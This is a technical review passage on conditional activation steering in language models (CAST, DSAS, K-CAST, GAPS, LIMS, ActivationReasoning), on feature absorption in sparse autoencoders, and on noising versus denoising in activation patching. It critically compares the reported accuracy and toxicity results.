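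The refusal rates on harmful prompts may be inflated. A response counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "violence". A response that explains how to commit a crime could easily contain one of these words. The base models' scores have the same problem, so the improvements over them are more reliable than the absolute rates.

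As with LIMS, the gate may also be responding to something other than the intended condition. "Name two countries that use the Euro" differs from a request for insults in topic and tone, and Zephyr's gate checks as early as layer 2. Prompts like the chemistry teacher's would better test for false activations.

The settings don't transfer between models either, and Lee and colleagues describe CAST as highly sensitive to them. Useful thresholds were between 0.0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr. The steering strength α ranged from 1.1 to 26 across the seven models.

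### Combining and inverting conditions

A second experiment partly addresses the topic problem. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts to be about sex, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health, while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". They built a condition vector for each category and could make a model refuse one category while answering others. Sentence structure can't explain this result, but vocabulary still could.

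Several conditions can share a behaviour vector. The rule "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse" adds the refusal vector v when the similarity for either condition passes that condition's threshold, and the two checks can happen at different layers. Subtracting v instead removes refusals. Rules that added refusals for some categories and removed them for others tended to interfere with each other.

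Reversing the comparison gives "if the prompt is *not* about health, refuse", which would suit a medical assistant. This rule also worked for categories absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the gate opens for anything that doesn't resemble the permitted category. It has the same weakness as the inhibitory gate in the toy model. If the condition vector doesn't detect that a question is about health, the model refuses it. The rule worked best when prompts in the permitted category were far in meaning from the others. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

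### Checking at every token

A single check on the prompt can't respond to anything that happens later. If a user asks for a story and the story turns abusive halfway through, steering stays off. If the check turns steering on by mistake, it stays on for the whole answer.

A gate that checks every token can open when the abuse begins and close when it ends, but it has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly opened on 1% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly open at least once in 87% of 200-token answers. A single wrong push may do little harm. The greater risk is that the gate is applied to kinds of tokens it wasn't fitted on, as the LIMS gate was before the last token of the prompt.

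Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, soften the per-token gate. Their method, DSAS, trains a linear probe at each layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text and uses its output as the strength of steering:

g = ρ(θ·h + b)

h′ = h + gλv

Here θ is the probe's weight vector, ρ is the sigmoid function, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the overall strength. This formula is for an added vector, but DSAS can also scale other kinds of steering. Like m-LIMS, DSAS steers in proportion to its score and has no fully off state, but it never steers in the opposite direction.

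The probe is trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, using each sentence's average activation because the individual tokens are unlabelled. It is then applied to single tokens, whose activations are more spread out than the averages. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens it classified as toxic and non-toxic were on average 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages. The researchers use this difference to explain why DSAS needs a larger λ than ordinary steering.

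They compared methods on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. For each method they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity (how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. These are the toxicity scores, in per cent:

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
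| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Difference of means, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

On Gemma 2, CAST did much worse than steering with no gate. It left perplexity and MMLU almost unchanged, so it could have steered more strongly within the limits. This suggests that its gate missed many toxic prompts, though a poor behaviour vector could have the same effect. The comparison doesn't show that checking every token is better, because DSAS also detects the condition differently. A direct test would keep both vectors the same and change only how often the gate checks.

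If the probe can't separate the two kinds of text, its output stays around 0.5 and every token gets about half the steering vector. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since the method falls back to ordinary steering. But it then fails completely to implement "if P then Q", because Q no longer depends on P.

### When the vector pushes the wrong way

Checking the condition more accurately doesn't help if the steering vector has the wrong effect when it is applied. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors, applied without a condition, on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely relative to the alternative, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the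 samples, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The best vectors came from datasets where the individual differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups overlapped little along the vector. Researchers can measure both properties before building a gate. The experiments used only Llama 2 7B Chat and one-token answers, so the one-third figure may not apply to refusals written out in full.

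K-CAST addresses a case where the same steering vector helps on some inputs and hurts on others. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted models to judge whether an argument is logically valid regardless of whether it is believable. For example, "All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; therefore all edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. They generated about 16,000 arguments covering every combination of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible.

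The steering vector d is the average activation when the model answers correctly minus the average when it answers wrongly. Adding d generally made models more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed strength gave better overall results than no steering, so the gate has to choose whether to add or subtract d.

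The researchers first adapted CAST to do this with one condition vector for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments, following whichever was more similar to the activation. Averaging many examples into one vector can lose information, so K-CAST stores the training activations individually. For a new argument it finds the k most similar ones and takes a majority vote:

h′ = h − yαd

where y is 1 if most of the neighbours are valid and −1 if most are invalid. The "content effect" in the table is the average gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, and between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

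| | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B: accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8 | 17.5 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0 | 15.7 | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6 | 4.0 | 85.3 | 5.2 |

The gain of almost 15 points applies only to Llama. On Qwen, K-CAST reduced the content effect but didn't improve accuracy, and CAST did slightly better on both measures.

In this task the condition is also the correct answer. The gate classifies the argument as valid or invalid, then steers the model towards that answer. The Llama result is good evidence that the activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use when it answers. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons better, since strong enough steering would make it repeat the neighbours' vote. The vote may also depend on familiar argument patterns, because the dataset draws on a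 fixed list of them. Holding some patterns out of the training set would test this.

K-CAST has no "off" state either. Given a recipe, it would still find the nearest syllogisms and steer the model in one direction or the other. Valentino and colleagues checked for side effects on other text and reasoning tasks, but with fixed-strength steering on different models. In those tests, Gemma 2 9B's score on another deduction test still fell from 62.2% to 52.2%.

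### A gate for each dimension

CAST and DSAS multiply the whole steering vector by a single number. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, published in September 2026, decide separately for each of the 2,000 or so numbers in the activation. The update is

h′ = h + αg(h)·(s ∗ m(h) ∗ v)

where g is a CAST or DSAS gate, s and m are lists of zeros and ones, and ∗ multiplies lists entry by entry. The vector changes a dimension only if s and m are both 1 there.

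The list s is fixed in advance. For each dimension, the researchers calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A value of 0.5 means that the dimension carries no information about the concept. By chance alone, the estimate varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. GAPS keeps a dimension if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, as in the toxicity experiment, anything outside 0.46 to 0.54 is enough.

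GAPS recomputes the list m at every token. It fits one normal (Gaussian) distribution to each dimension's values on unwanted examples and another to its values on wanted ones. It steers the dimension only if the current value is more probable under the unwanted distribution. Suppose a dimension averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread. GAPS would steer the dimension at a value of 1.6, which is closer to the toxic average, but not at 0.4. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of text are equally common, which overestimates how common toxic text is in most real uses.

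The percentages of toxic continuations, under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS comparison (but scoring MMLU by the probability of the correct option), were:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with s only | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| DSAS with m only | 1.26 | 1.86 |
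| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

On Gemma, GAPS reduced the number of toxic continuations out of 5,000 from 176 with DSAS alone to 24 (0.48%). Most of the improvement comes from m, and on Qwen, adding s to m made the DSAS result slightly worse. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the 7σ₀ cutoff using the same Gemma experiment, but cutoffs from 5σ₀ to 9σ₀ all gave between 0.40% and 0.70% toxic continuations, so this choice doesn't explain the advantage over DSAS.

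The "CAST" in this table, unlike the original, checks its condition at every generated token. This version performs about as well as DSAS, slightly worse on Gemma and slightly better on Qwen, so the choice between a step gate and a smooth one seems to matter less than the earlier comparison suggested.

GAPS selects single dimensions, but if concepts are directions, a concept could be spread across so many dimensions that none passes the test. If 2,000 independent dimensions each had an AUROC of 0.53, a probe that combined them would separate the two groups almost perfectly, yet with 700 examples of each kind GAPS would discard every one. The toxicity results suggest that enough dimensions were individually informative in these two models. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia and scores on MMLU for text without the condition. As with the MT-Bench scores for LIMS, false activations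 on a small group of harmless prompts could have little effect on these averages.

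## Rules with several conditions: LIMS formulas and ActivationReasoning

Each gate so far has tested a single condition, although CAST can attach several separate conditions to one behaviour. Many rules combine several conditions. For example, a shop might want its assistant to offer a return only if the customer asks for a refund and the item arrived damaged. LIMS can implement this rule by multiplying gates inside the model. ActivationReasoning, a method from October 2025, instead reads concepts from the model's activations, passes them to a separate logic program, and steers the model towards the program's conclusion.

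### Turning a formula into circuits

Kalajdzievski claims that LIMS can implement any formula of propositional logic, which means any combination of statements using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Every such formula has an equivalent in conjunctive normal form, where "and" joins a series of clauses and each clause contains only statements or their negations, joined by "or". For example:

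(¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ Q) ∧ (A ∨ R)

The first clause is false only when A and B are true and Q is false, so it is equivalent to (A ∧ B) → Q. By the same reasoning, the second is equivalent to ¬A → R. Any clause can be turned into an implication by negating every statement except the last and moving the negated statements to the left of the arrow.

Each implication then becomes a circuit. Let f_A be a gate that equals 1 when it detects A and 0 otherwise. The circuit for (A ∧ B) → Q adds

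q · f_A · f_B

to the layer's output. The product is 1 only when both gates are open, so multiplication does the work of "and" within a condition. To combine the clauses, Kalajdzievski adds their circuits together, which here gives q·f_A·f_B + r·f_¬A.

He suggests starting from the behaviours and writing down the exact condition for each. A condition that contains "or" can be split, because (A ∨ B) → Q is equivalent to A → Q together with B → Q. He doesn't discuss the case where A and B are both present, in which the two circuits add 2q. This may be too strong if someone set the strength for a single q. Using A → Q and (¬A ∧ B) → Q instead avoids the problem, since the two conditions never hold together.

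### A customer-service program

Kalajdzievski tested the method on a small program that reads a list of keywords and chooses one of six replies:

| Keywords | Reply |
|---|---|
| refund, late delivery | apologise and issue a refund |
| refund, damaged item, no late delivery | arrange a return and refund |
| refund, neither of these problems | ask for the order ID |
| missing item, express shipping, no refund | escalate the case |
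| missing item, no express shipping, no refund | check with the warehouse |
| neither refund nor missing item | ask the customer to clarify |

The circuit for the second row is

q₁ · f_refund · f_¬late · f_damaged

For the list "damaged_item, refund", all three gates are open and the circuit adds q₁. If the list also contains "late_delivery", f_¬late is 0, so the product is 0, and the circuit for the first row adds its own vector instead. Exactly one row applies to any list, so the model gets exactly one steering vector if every gate is right.

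The training set consisted of all 86 ordered lists of up to three keywords. The 200 test lists could also contain irrelevant keywords, such as "password_reset", and each reply was correct for an equal number of lists. Although the prompt explained the rules in full, the base model chose the correct reply only 51.0% of the time. With LIMS, accuracy rose to 81.0%.

Some of LIMS's 30-point improvement may come from making the model depart from the prompt, which sometimes conflicts with the program. Under the prompt's rules, the model should choose a single shipping problem, with late delivery taking priority over damage, and damage over a missing item. If a list contains "late_delivery" and "missing_item" but not "refund", these rules lead to the request for clarification, but the program ignores the late delivery and responds to the missing item. A model that follows the prompt exactly therefore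 gives the wrong answer under the program's rules. This conflict affects 22 of the 86 training lists and could affect up to a third of the test lists.

The conditions are also unusually easy to detect, because each one is the presence or absence of a particular keyword. With vaguer conditions, errors would accumulate. If three gates were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time.

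The experiment also doesn't show that the products were necessary. Kalajdzievski mentions the simpler option of fitting one sensing vector to examples of the whole condition. This also works with m-LIMS, whereas a product of gates can't be merged into the model's weights. For the second row, a single gate could add 1 for "refund", add 1 for "damaged_item" and subtract 1 for "late_delivery". The total is 2 when the condition holds and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 is enough. The same method works for every row, but he doesn't report how a single gate performed.

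### All four tasks in one model

Adding circuits together could also cause interference between unrelated rules. To test this, Kalajdzievski put the circuits for HaluEval, SQuAD 2, AdvBench and chain-of-thought reasoning into the same model. Some of these were two-sided, so the LIMS model contained six implications and the m-LIMS model five. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows (as before, GSM8K accuracy is relative to the chain-of-thought prompt):

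| | HaluEval | SQuAD 2 | AdvBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMS, one task per model | 83.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| LIMS, all four tasks | 81.3 | 78.5 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| m-LIMS, one task per model | 84.7 | 79.9 | 94.8 | 76.8 |
| m-LIMS, all four tasks | 81.7 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 77.5 |

No score fell by more than three points, though he had to readjust the steering strengths for m-LIMS. The GSM8K result for LIMS is the most informative because the maths problems use the same prompt as SQuAD 2, including the option to decline. If the SQuAD 2 gate had often opened on them, the model would have declined to solve them and the score would have dropped. The experiment didn't include prompts that meet two conditions at once, such as a harmful request in the form of a maths problem. On such a prompt, the steering would push the model towards both refusing and reasoning step by step.

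### Where the circuits and the logic differ

A circuit runs in one direction, from a condition to a behaviour, so P → Q and its contrapositive, ¬Q → ¬P, lead to different circuits even though they are logically equivalent. For the rule "if an answer gives legal advice, it includes a disclaimer", the first circuit would detect legal advice and steer the model towards a disclaimer. The contrapositive circuit would detect that there is no disclaimer and steer the model away from legal advice. With only the first circuit, nothing would stop the model from giving legal advice when the disclaimer fails to appear.

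Longer clauses allow more choices. The clause ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ Q could become any of these:

- (A ∧ B) → Q
- (A ∧ ¬Q) → ¬B
- (B ∧ ¬Q) → ¬A

Kalajdzievski's construction steers whichever statement comes last, but the order of statements in an "or" has no logical meaning, so a person has to choose which one to steer. He recommends starting from a list of behaviours, which determines the choice. But a clause such as "the prompt is in English or in French" depends only on the user, so no steering vector can make it true. The claim that LIMS can implement any formula should therefore be restricted to formulas in which every clause contains at least one statement about the model's behaviour.

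Circuits also differ from logical rules when two rules conflict. The rules A → Q and B → ¬Q imply that A and B never occur together. If a prompt meets both conditions anyway, one circuit promotes Q, the other suppresses it, and the outcome depends on their strengths.

Kalajdzievski handles chains of rules, such as A → B and B → C, by replacing B in the second rule with A, the condition that produces it, which gives A → C. This is valid only if the model never does B without A. If it does B for some other reason, C should still follow, but the new circuit has no gate that detects B.

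### What counts as a concept

The LIMS paper also defines concepts formally, through what it calls a space of concept-predicates. For a model Y and a random input X, this is a maximal set of yes-or-no properties that meets two conditions (Definition 3.1). The first is that any members P₀, …, Pₙ of the set are independent, given the input and the output:

Pr(P₀, …, Pₙ | Y(X), X) = Pr(P₀ | Y(X), X) × … × Pr(Pₙ | Y(X), X)

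The second condition is that for every input, some members of the set are enough to determine the model's output probabilities. "Maximal" means that adding any other property would break a condition.

The first condition, which is supposed to ensure that concepts are disentangled, rules out almost nothing because it conditions on the input X. Once we know the input, every property that it determines has probability 0 or 1, so any two such properties satisfy the equation, however closely related they are. For example, "harmful" and "not harmful" satisfy it for a harmful request because the probability that both hold is 0 and the product of their probabilities is 1 × 0 = 0.

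Adding such a property never breaks either condition, so a maximal set must contain all of them, including "harmful", "not harmful", "harmful or written in French" and "has an odd number of words". Kalajdzievski proves that a maximal set exists by starting with properties of the form "token t is at position i" and extending this collection with the axiom of choice. There is a choice to make only for properties with some randomness of their own. Removing X from the independence condition would make it a real restriction, but his starting collection would no longer satisfy it. "Cat" and "dog" can't both be the third token, so those two properties aren't independent.

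Definition 3.2 then states the linear representation hypothesis for this set. For every P in it, there must be a fixed group of neurons, with activations h, such that for any ε > 0 some vector p and threshold b satisfy

Pr(P(X) ≠ σ(p·h(X) − b)) < ε

In other words, a single gate must be able to detect each property as accurately as we like.

Exclusive-or is a useful test. It is true when exactly one of A and B is true, and it belongs to the set whenever A and B do. Suppose h has two numbers, one for A and one for B, each 0 or 1. A gate for exclusive-or would need all of the following:

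- p₁ > b and p₂ > b, to open when only one is true
- b ≥ 0, to stay shut when neither is true
- p₁ + p₂ ≤ b, to stay shut when both are true

Adding the first two inequalities gives p₁ + p₂ > 2b. Since 2b is at least b, this contradicts the last inequality. The best gate gets three of the four cases right, so its error rate is at least 25% if the cases are equally common.

A model could get round this by computing "A and B" in a third neuron. With h = (A, B, A ∧ B), the vector p = (1, 1, −2) and the threshold 0.5 detect exclusive-or perfectly. One exclusive-or is therefore not enough to refute Definition 3.2. But the model would need to do something similar for every property in the set, and there are far too many. By Radon's theorem, any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary separates. Let n be the number of activations at the last token. A vocabulary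 of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token prompts, which is far more than n. Some way of dividing these prompts into two groups is therefore beyond any single gate, yet "belongs to the first group" is a property in the set. If ε is smaller than the probability of each of these prompts, the definition fails. (Including activations at other positions doesn't help, because the number of possible prompts grows much faster with length than the number of activations.)

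So the hypothesis as written is false for practically any language model. The circuits don't depend on the hypothesis, since a LIMS rule requires only that its own conditions are detectable. Exclusive-or also shows why products of gates are useful, because the rules (A ∧ ¬B) → Q and (¬A ∧ B) → Q implement it even when no single sensing vector can.

### ActivationReasoning: keeping the logic outside the model

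In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary rule engine to do the logic. The method begins with a dictionary that gives each concept a name, a way of detecting it from sparse-autoencoder latents, and a threshold. The simplest detector uses the single latent whose average activity differs most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. Other detectors use a weighted sum of several latents or a small decision tree.

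As the model reads a text, the method records which concepts exceed their thresholds, either at single tokens or on average over the whole text. The rule engine treats these concepts as true and applies rules that a person has written. With the rule

Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

it can infer "Golden Gate Bridge" even if the autoencoder has no latent for the bridge. The engine adds each conclusion to the list of true statements and repeats the process until no rule gives anything new, a procedure called forward chaining. A developer can inspect the conclusions or use them to steer the model, by adding the directions of a concept's latents to the residual stream.

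Helff and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B using PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems about invented creatures. In one example, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, and every impus is a zumpus. No zumpus is fast, so the statement "Alex is not fast" follows in five steps. The researchers used 500 problems to find the concepts and 2,000 others for each test.

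ActivationReasoning introduces Rail2Country, a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a train with three coloured cars and has to identify the country whose flag it matches. One version names the colours, and the other uses comparisons such as "like a tomato". Each version has 300 test problems.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. In "reasoning with voting", the instruction-tuned version of the model wrote out its reasoning four times, and the most common answer was used. GPT-4o is a larger model from 2024.

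| | PrOntoQA, 1 step | PrOntoQA, 5 steps | Trains, named colours | Trains, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 51.0 | 50.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama, reasoning with voting | 92.4 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama, ActivationReasoning | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemma | 48.5 | 47.9 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| Gemma, reasoning with voting | 96.9 | 60.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemma, ActivationReasoning | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 86.0 |
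| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 |

On PrOntoQA, accuracy with ActivationReasoning stays the same however many steps a problem needs. We should expect this, because a rule engine does the deduction instead of the language model, and the engine doesn't become less reliable over five steps. The researchers gave the engine the problem's rules in logical form, and the model's activations only had to identify the concepts. A vector for "true" or "false", which the researchers had selected by hand, then pushed the model towards the engine's answer.

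ActivationReasoning also gave the instruction-tuned models the same structured rules as text, and their accuracy on PrOntoQA stayed close to 50%. The format of the rules therefore doesn't explain their low accuracy, but these models still had no rule engine. A better comparison would have a language model translate the question into logic and the same engine answer it, without using activations. The same issue affects the results on ProverQA, a test with more natural wording and a third possible answer, "uncertain". ActivationReasoning raised Llama's accuracy on the hardest ProverQA problems from 36.8% to 70.8%, again with the rules supplied in logical form.

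In the train results for Llama, ActivationReasoning detected every named colour correctly, but the model gave the right country only 74.7% of the time, and 5% of the time for Nigeria. The conclusion was available, but steering failed to get it into the answer, much as in the AdvBench experiment with LIMS. Reasoning with voting did better than ActivationReasoning for Llama on both versions, but it generated about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for ActivationReasoning.

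The printed rules for this task don't capture the order of the cars. The rule for France, blue ∧ white ∧ red, is logically the same as the rule for the Netherlands, red ∧ white ∧ blue. A French train would also satisfy Austria's rule, red ∧ white ∧ red. Gemma with ActivationReasoning nevertheless got 100% of the French trains and 95% of the Dutch ones right when the colours were named. The implementation must therefore take order into account, perhaps through the token positions, but Helff and colleagues don't explain how.

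Accuracy is also sensitive to the steering settings. On one-step PrOntoQA problems, Gemma scored 94% with a steering strength of 0.4, but 76% with 0.3 and 34% with 0.6. The 34% is worse than guessing, presumably because strong steering often kept the model from giving either answer. Using five latents per concept instead of seven reduced accuracy from 94% to 59%.

The safety experiment involved detection only. BeaverTails contains questions and answers with labels for 14 kinds of harm, and the researchers wrote rules such as "terrorism → unsafe". On Llama, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative examples) was 57.9% for the most active latent alone, 73.4% for a selected latent with a fitted threshold, 79.2% for several latents and 83.0% for decision trees. Every rule has a single premise, so the logic amounts to one large "or", and the gains must come from better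 detectors, which the researchers fitted to labelled examples. They didn't compare these detectors with a linear probe on the raw activations, although in *AxBench* simple probes detected concepts much better than unselected latents. For misinformation, even the decision tree reached only 62.0%.

### Feature absorption

Rules of this kind depend on a latent being active whenever its concept is present. Training a sparse autoencoder can prevent this when one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of India and Asia. Every text about India is also about Asia, so if each has a latent, both should be active on "India". But having both active is redundant, and training penalises latent activity.

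Suppose that the activation is u for text about Asia in general and u + v for text about India, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. With one latent for u and another for v, "India" needs an activity of 1 from each, or 2 in total. If the India latent instead has the direction (u + v)/√2, it can reconstruct u + v perfectly on its own with an activity of √2, about 1.41. The encoder can keep the Asia latent inactive on "India" by giving it the weights u − v, which produce 1 on u and 0 on u + v. We might label this latent "Asia", but it now detects "Asia and not India". This is called feature absorption because the India latent has absorbed part of the Asia direction.

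In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped activating when the narrower one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

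Their tests on real language models used spelling. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it did not activate on "short", for which a separate latent was active. When they set the "short" latent to zero, the model became much worse at identifying the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect. The language model therefore still represented the first letter and used it, even though the autoencoder's "starts with S" latent was inactive.

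They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and larger or sparser dictionaries had more of it. Karvonen and colleagues later extended the measurement to cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. They found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at several levels, had the least absorption. Most of this evidence concerns first letters, so we can't infer from it how often absorption affects concepts such as "Asia". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2.

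Because of absorption, a rule such as "if the text is about Asia, mention the regional office" doesn't trigger on text about India. A rule such as "if the text is not about Asia, decline" triggers when it shouldn't, as with CAST's inverted conditions, so the model declines questions about India.

An explicit rule can fix both errors if we know which concept is missing. Adding India → Asia lets the engine infer "Asia" from the India latent before it applies the other rules. The BeaverTails rules already have this form, so "terrorism → unsafe" would work even if a general latent for unsafe text did not fire on terrorism. A person could write a rule for every country, but absorption is hard to predict and nobody can list every kind of harmful request. Each new rule also needs a reliable latent for the narrower concept.

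Combining several latents may not catch these exceptions automatically. ActivationReasoning selects latents by their average difference in activity. If only 2% of the texts about Asia mention India, the India latent will have a small average and may not be selected. Detecting "Asia" from the activation itself is simpler. In the example, the dot product with u is 1 for Asia in general and 1 for India, so a linear probe along u detects both. No autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested matched their linear probes at identifying first letters. Helff and colleagues note that their rule engine could use other detectors instead of a sparse autoencoder, though a probe would need labelled examples of each concept.

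## Testing by intervention whether a circuit computes AND or OR

With LIMS and CAST, a person writes the rule, so we know how its conditions combine. For a circuit that a model learned in training, we have to work this out by changing activations and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways of doing this, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

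### Noising and denoising

Both methods need a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is similar but doesn't produce it. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt could be "The Louvre is in". Patching between these two can find components that deal with the landmark, but not components that recognise English, because both prompts are in English.

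Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its activation on the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts one component's activation from the clean prompt. If the behaviour appears, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

Suppose that a gate has two inputs, A and B, which are both on (1) for the clean prompt and both off (0) for the corrupted prompt:

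| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | How we reach this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | clean prompt |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | noise A, or denoise B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | noise B, or denoise A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrupted prompt |

Noising A and denoising B both leave the gate with A off and B on, but noising starts with both inputs on, while denoising starts with both off. In an AND gate, noising either input alone switches the output from 1 to 0, so we find both inputs. Denoising either input alone leaves the output at 0 because the other input is still off, so we miss both.

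In the OR gate, noising A leaves the output at 1 because B keeps it on, so noising misses both inputs. Denoising either one switches the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. (In their list of results for the OR gate, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where they mean noising.)

If A and B each add 1 to the toy gate's score, a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate and a threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR gate. With three such inputs and a threshold of 1.5, the gate opens when at least two are on. It stays open when we noise one input, because two are still on, and stays shut when we denoise one, because the other two are still off. Both methods therefore miss all three inputs unless we patch them in pairs.

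Denoising can also show that a component's activation is sufficient to restore an output even when the component needs earlier ones to compute that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but only because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution.

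### When either of two triggers is enough

Noising can therefore be misleading about conditional behaviour. Suppose a model had learned the CAST rule "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse" in training. On a prompt that meets both conditions, noising the component that detects hate speech wouldn't stop the refusal. We might conclude that the component plays no part in refusals, although it would produce one by itself on most other hateful prompts. Denoising would reveal its role, and so would noising on a hateful prompt that doesn't ask for a legal opinion.

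Using a mixture of prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual search methods average each component's importance over a dataset and return one circuit. If half the prompts are hateful and half ask for legal opinions, each detector matters on only half of them, so the search may give both detectors middling scores without showing that they belong to separate mechanisms.

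Models also contain redundant components that act like OR gates. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Noising the original head would then show only about 30% of its contribution, which is usually still enough to detect.

One way to look for backups is to remove the known components and see which of the remaining ones become more important, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar check to circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After removing the circuit from each of four models, the researchers searched again and found almost nothing that could replace it. They note that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more connections,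 or one that a different dataset would reveal.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combined noising and denoising into a method for finding whole circuits. They define three gates by how one component (the receiver) depends on the components that feed into it (the senders):

- In an **AND gate**, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are active.
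- In an **OR gate**, one active sender is enough.
- In an **ADDER gate**, each sender makes its own contribution, and the receiver adds them up.

Each gate was built in a one-layer transformer with two heads. In the AND and OR gates, each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when removed. If x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) computes AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes OR. In the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5 when active, so the total is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2.5 depending on which heads are active.

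The first corollary extends the truth-table argument to AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

The search algorithm determines how much of an OR gate noising misses. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, working back from the output. If noising input A has little effect, ACDC leaves A corrupted and tests input B. With A corrupted, the gate depends on B alone, so noising B has a large effect and ACDC includes it in the circuit. ACDC therefore finds only the input it tests last. Faster methods that estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact find neither input.

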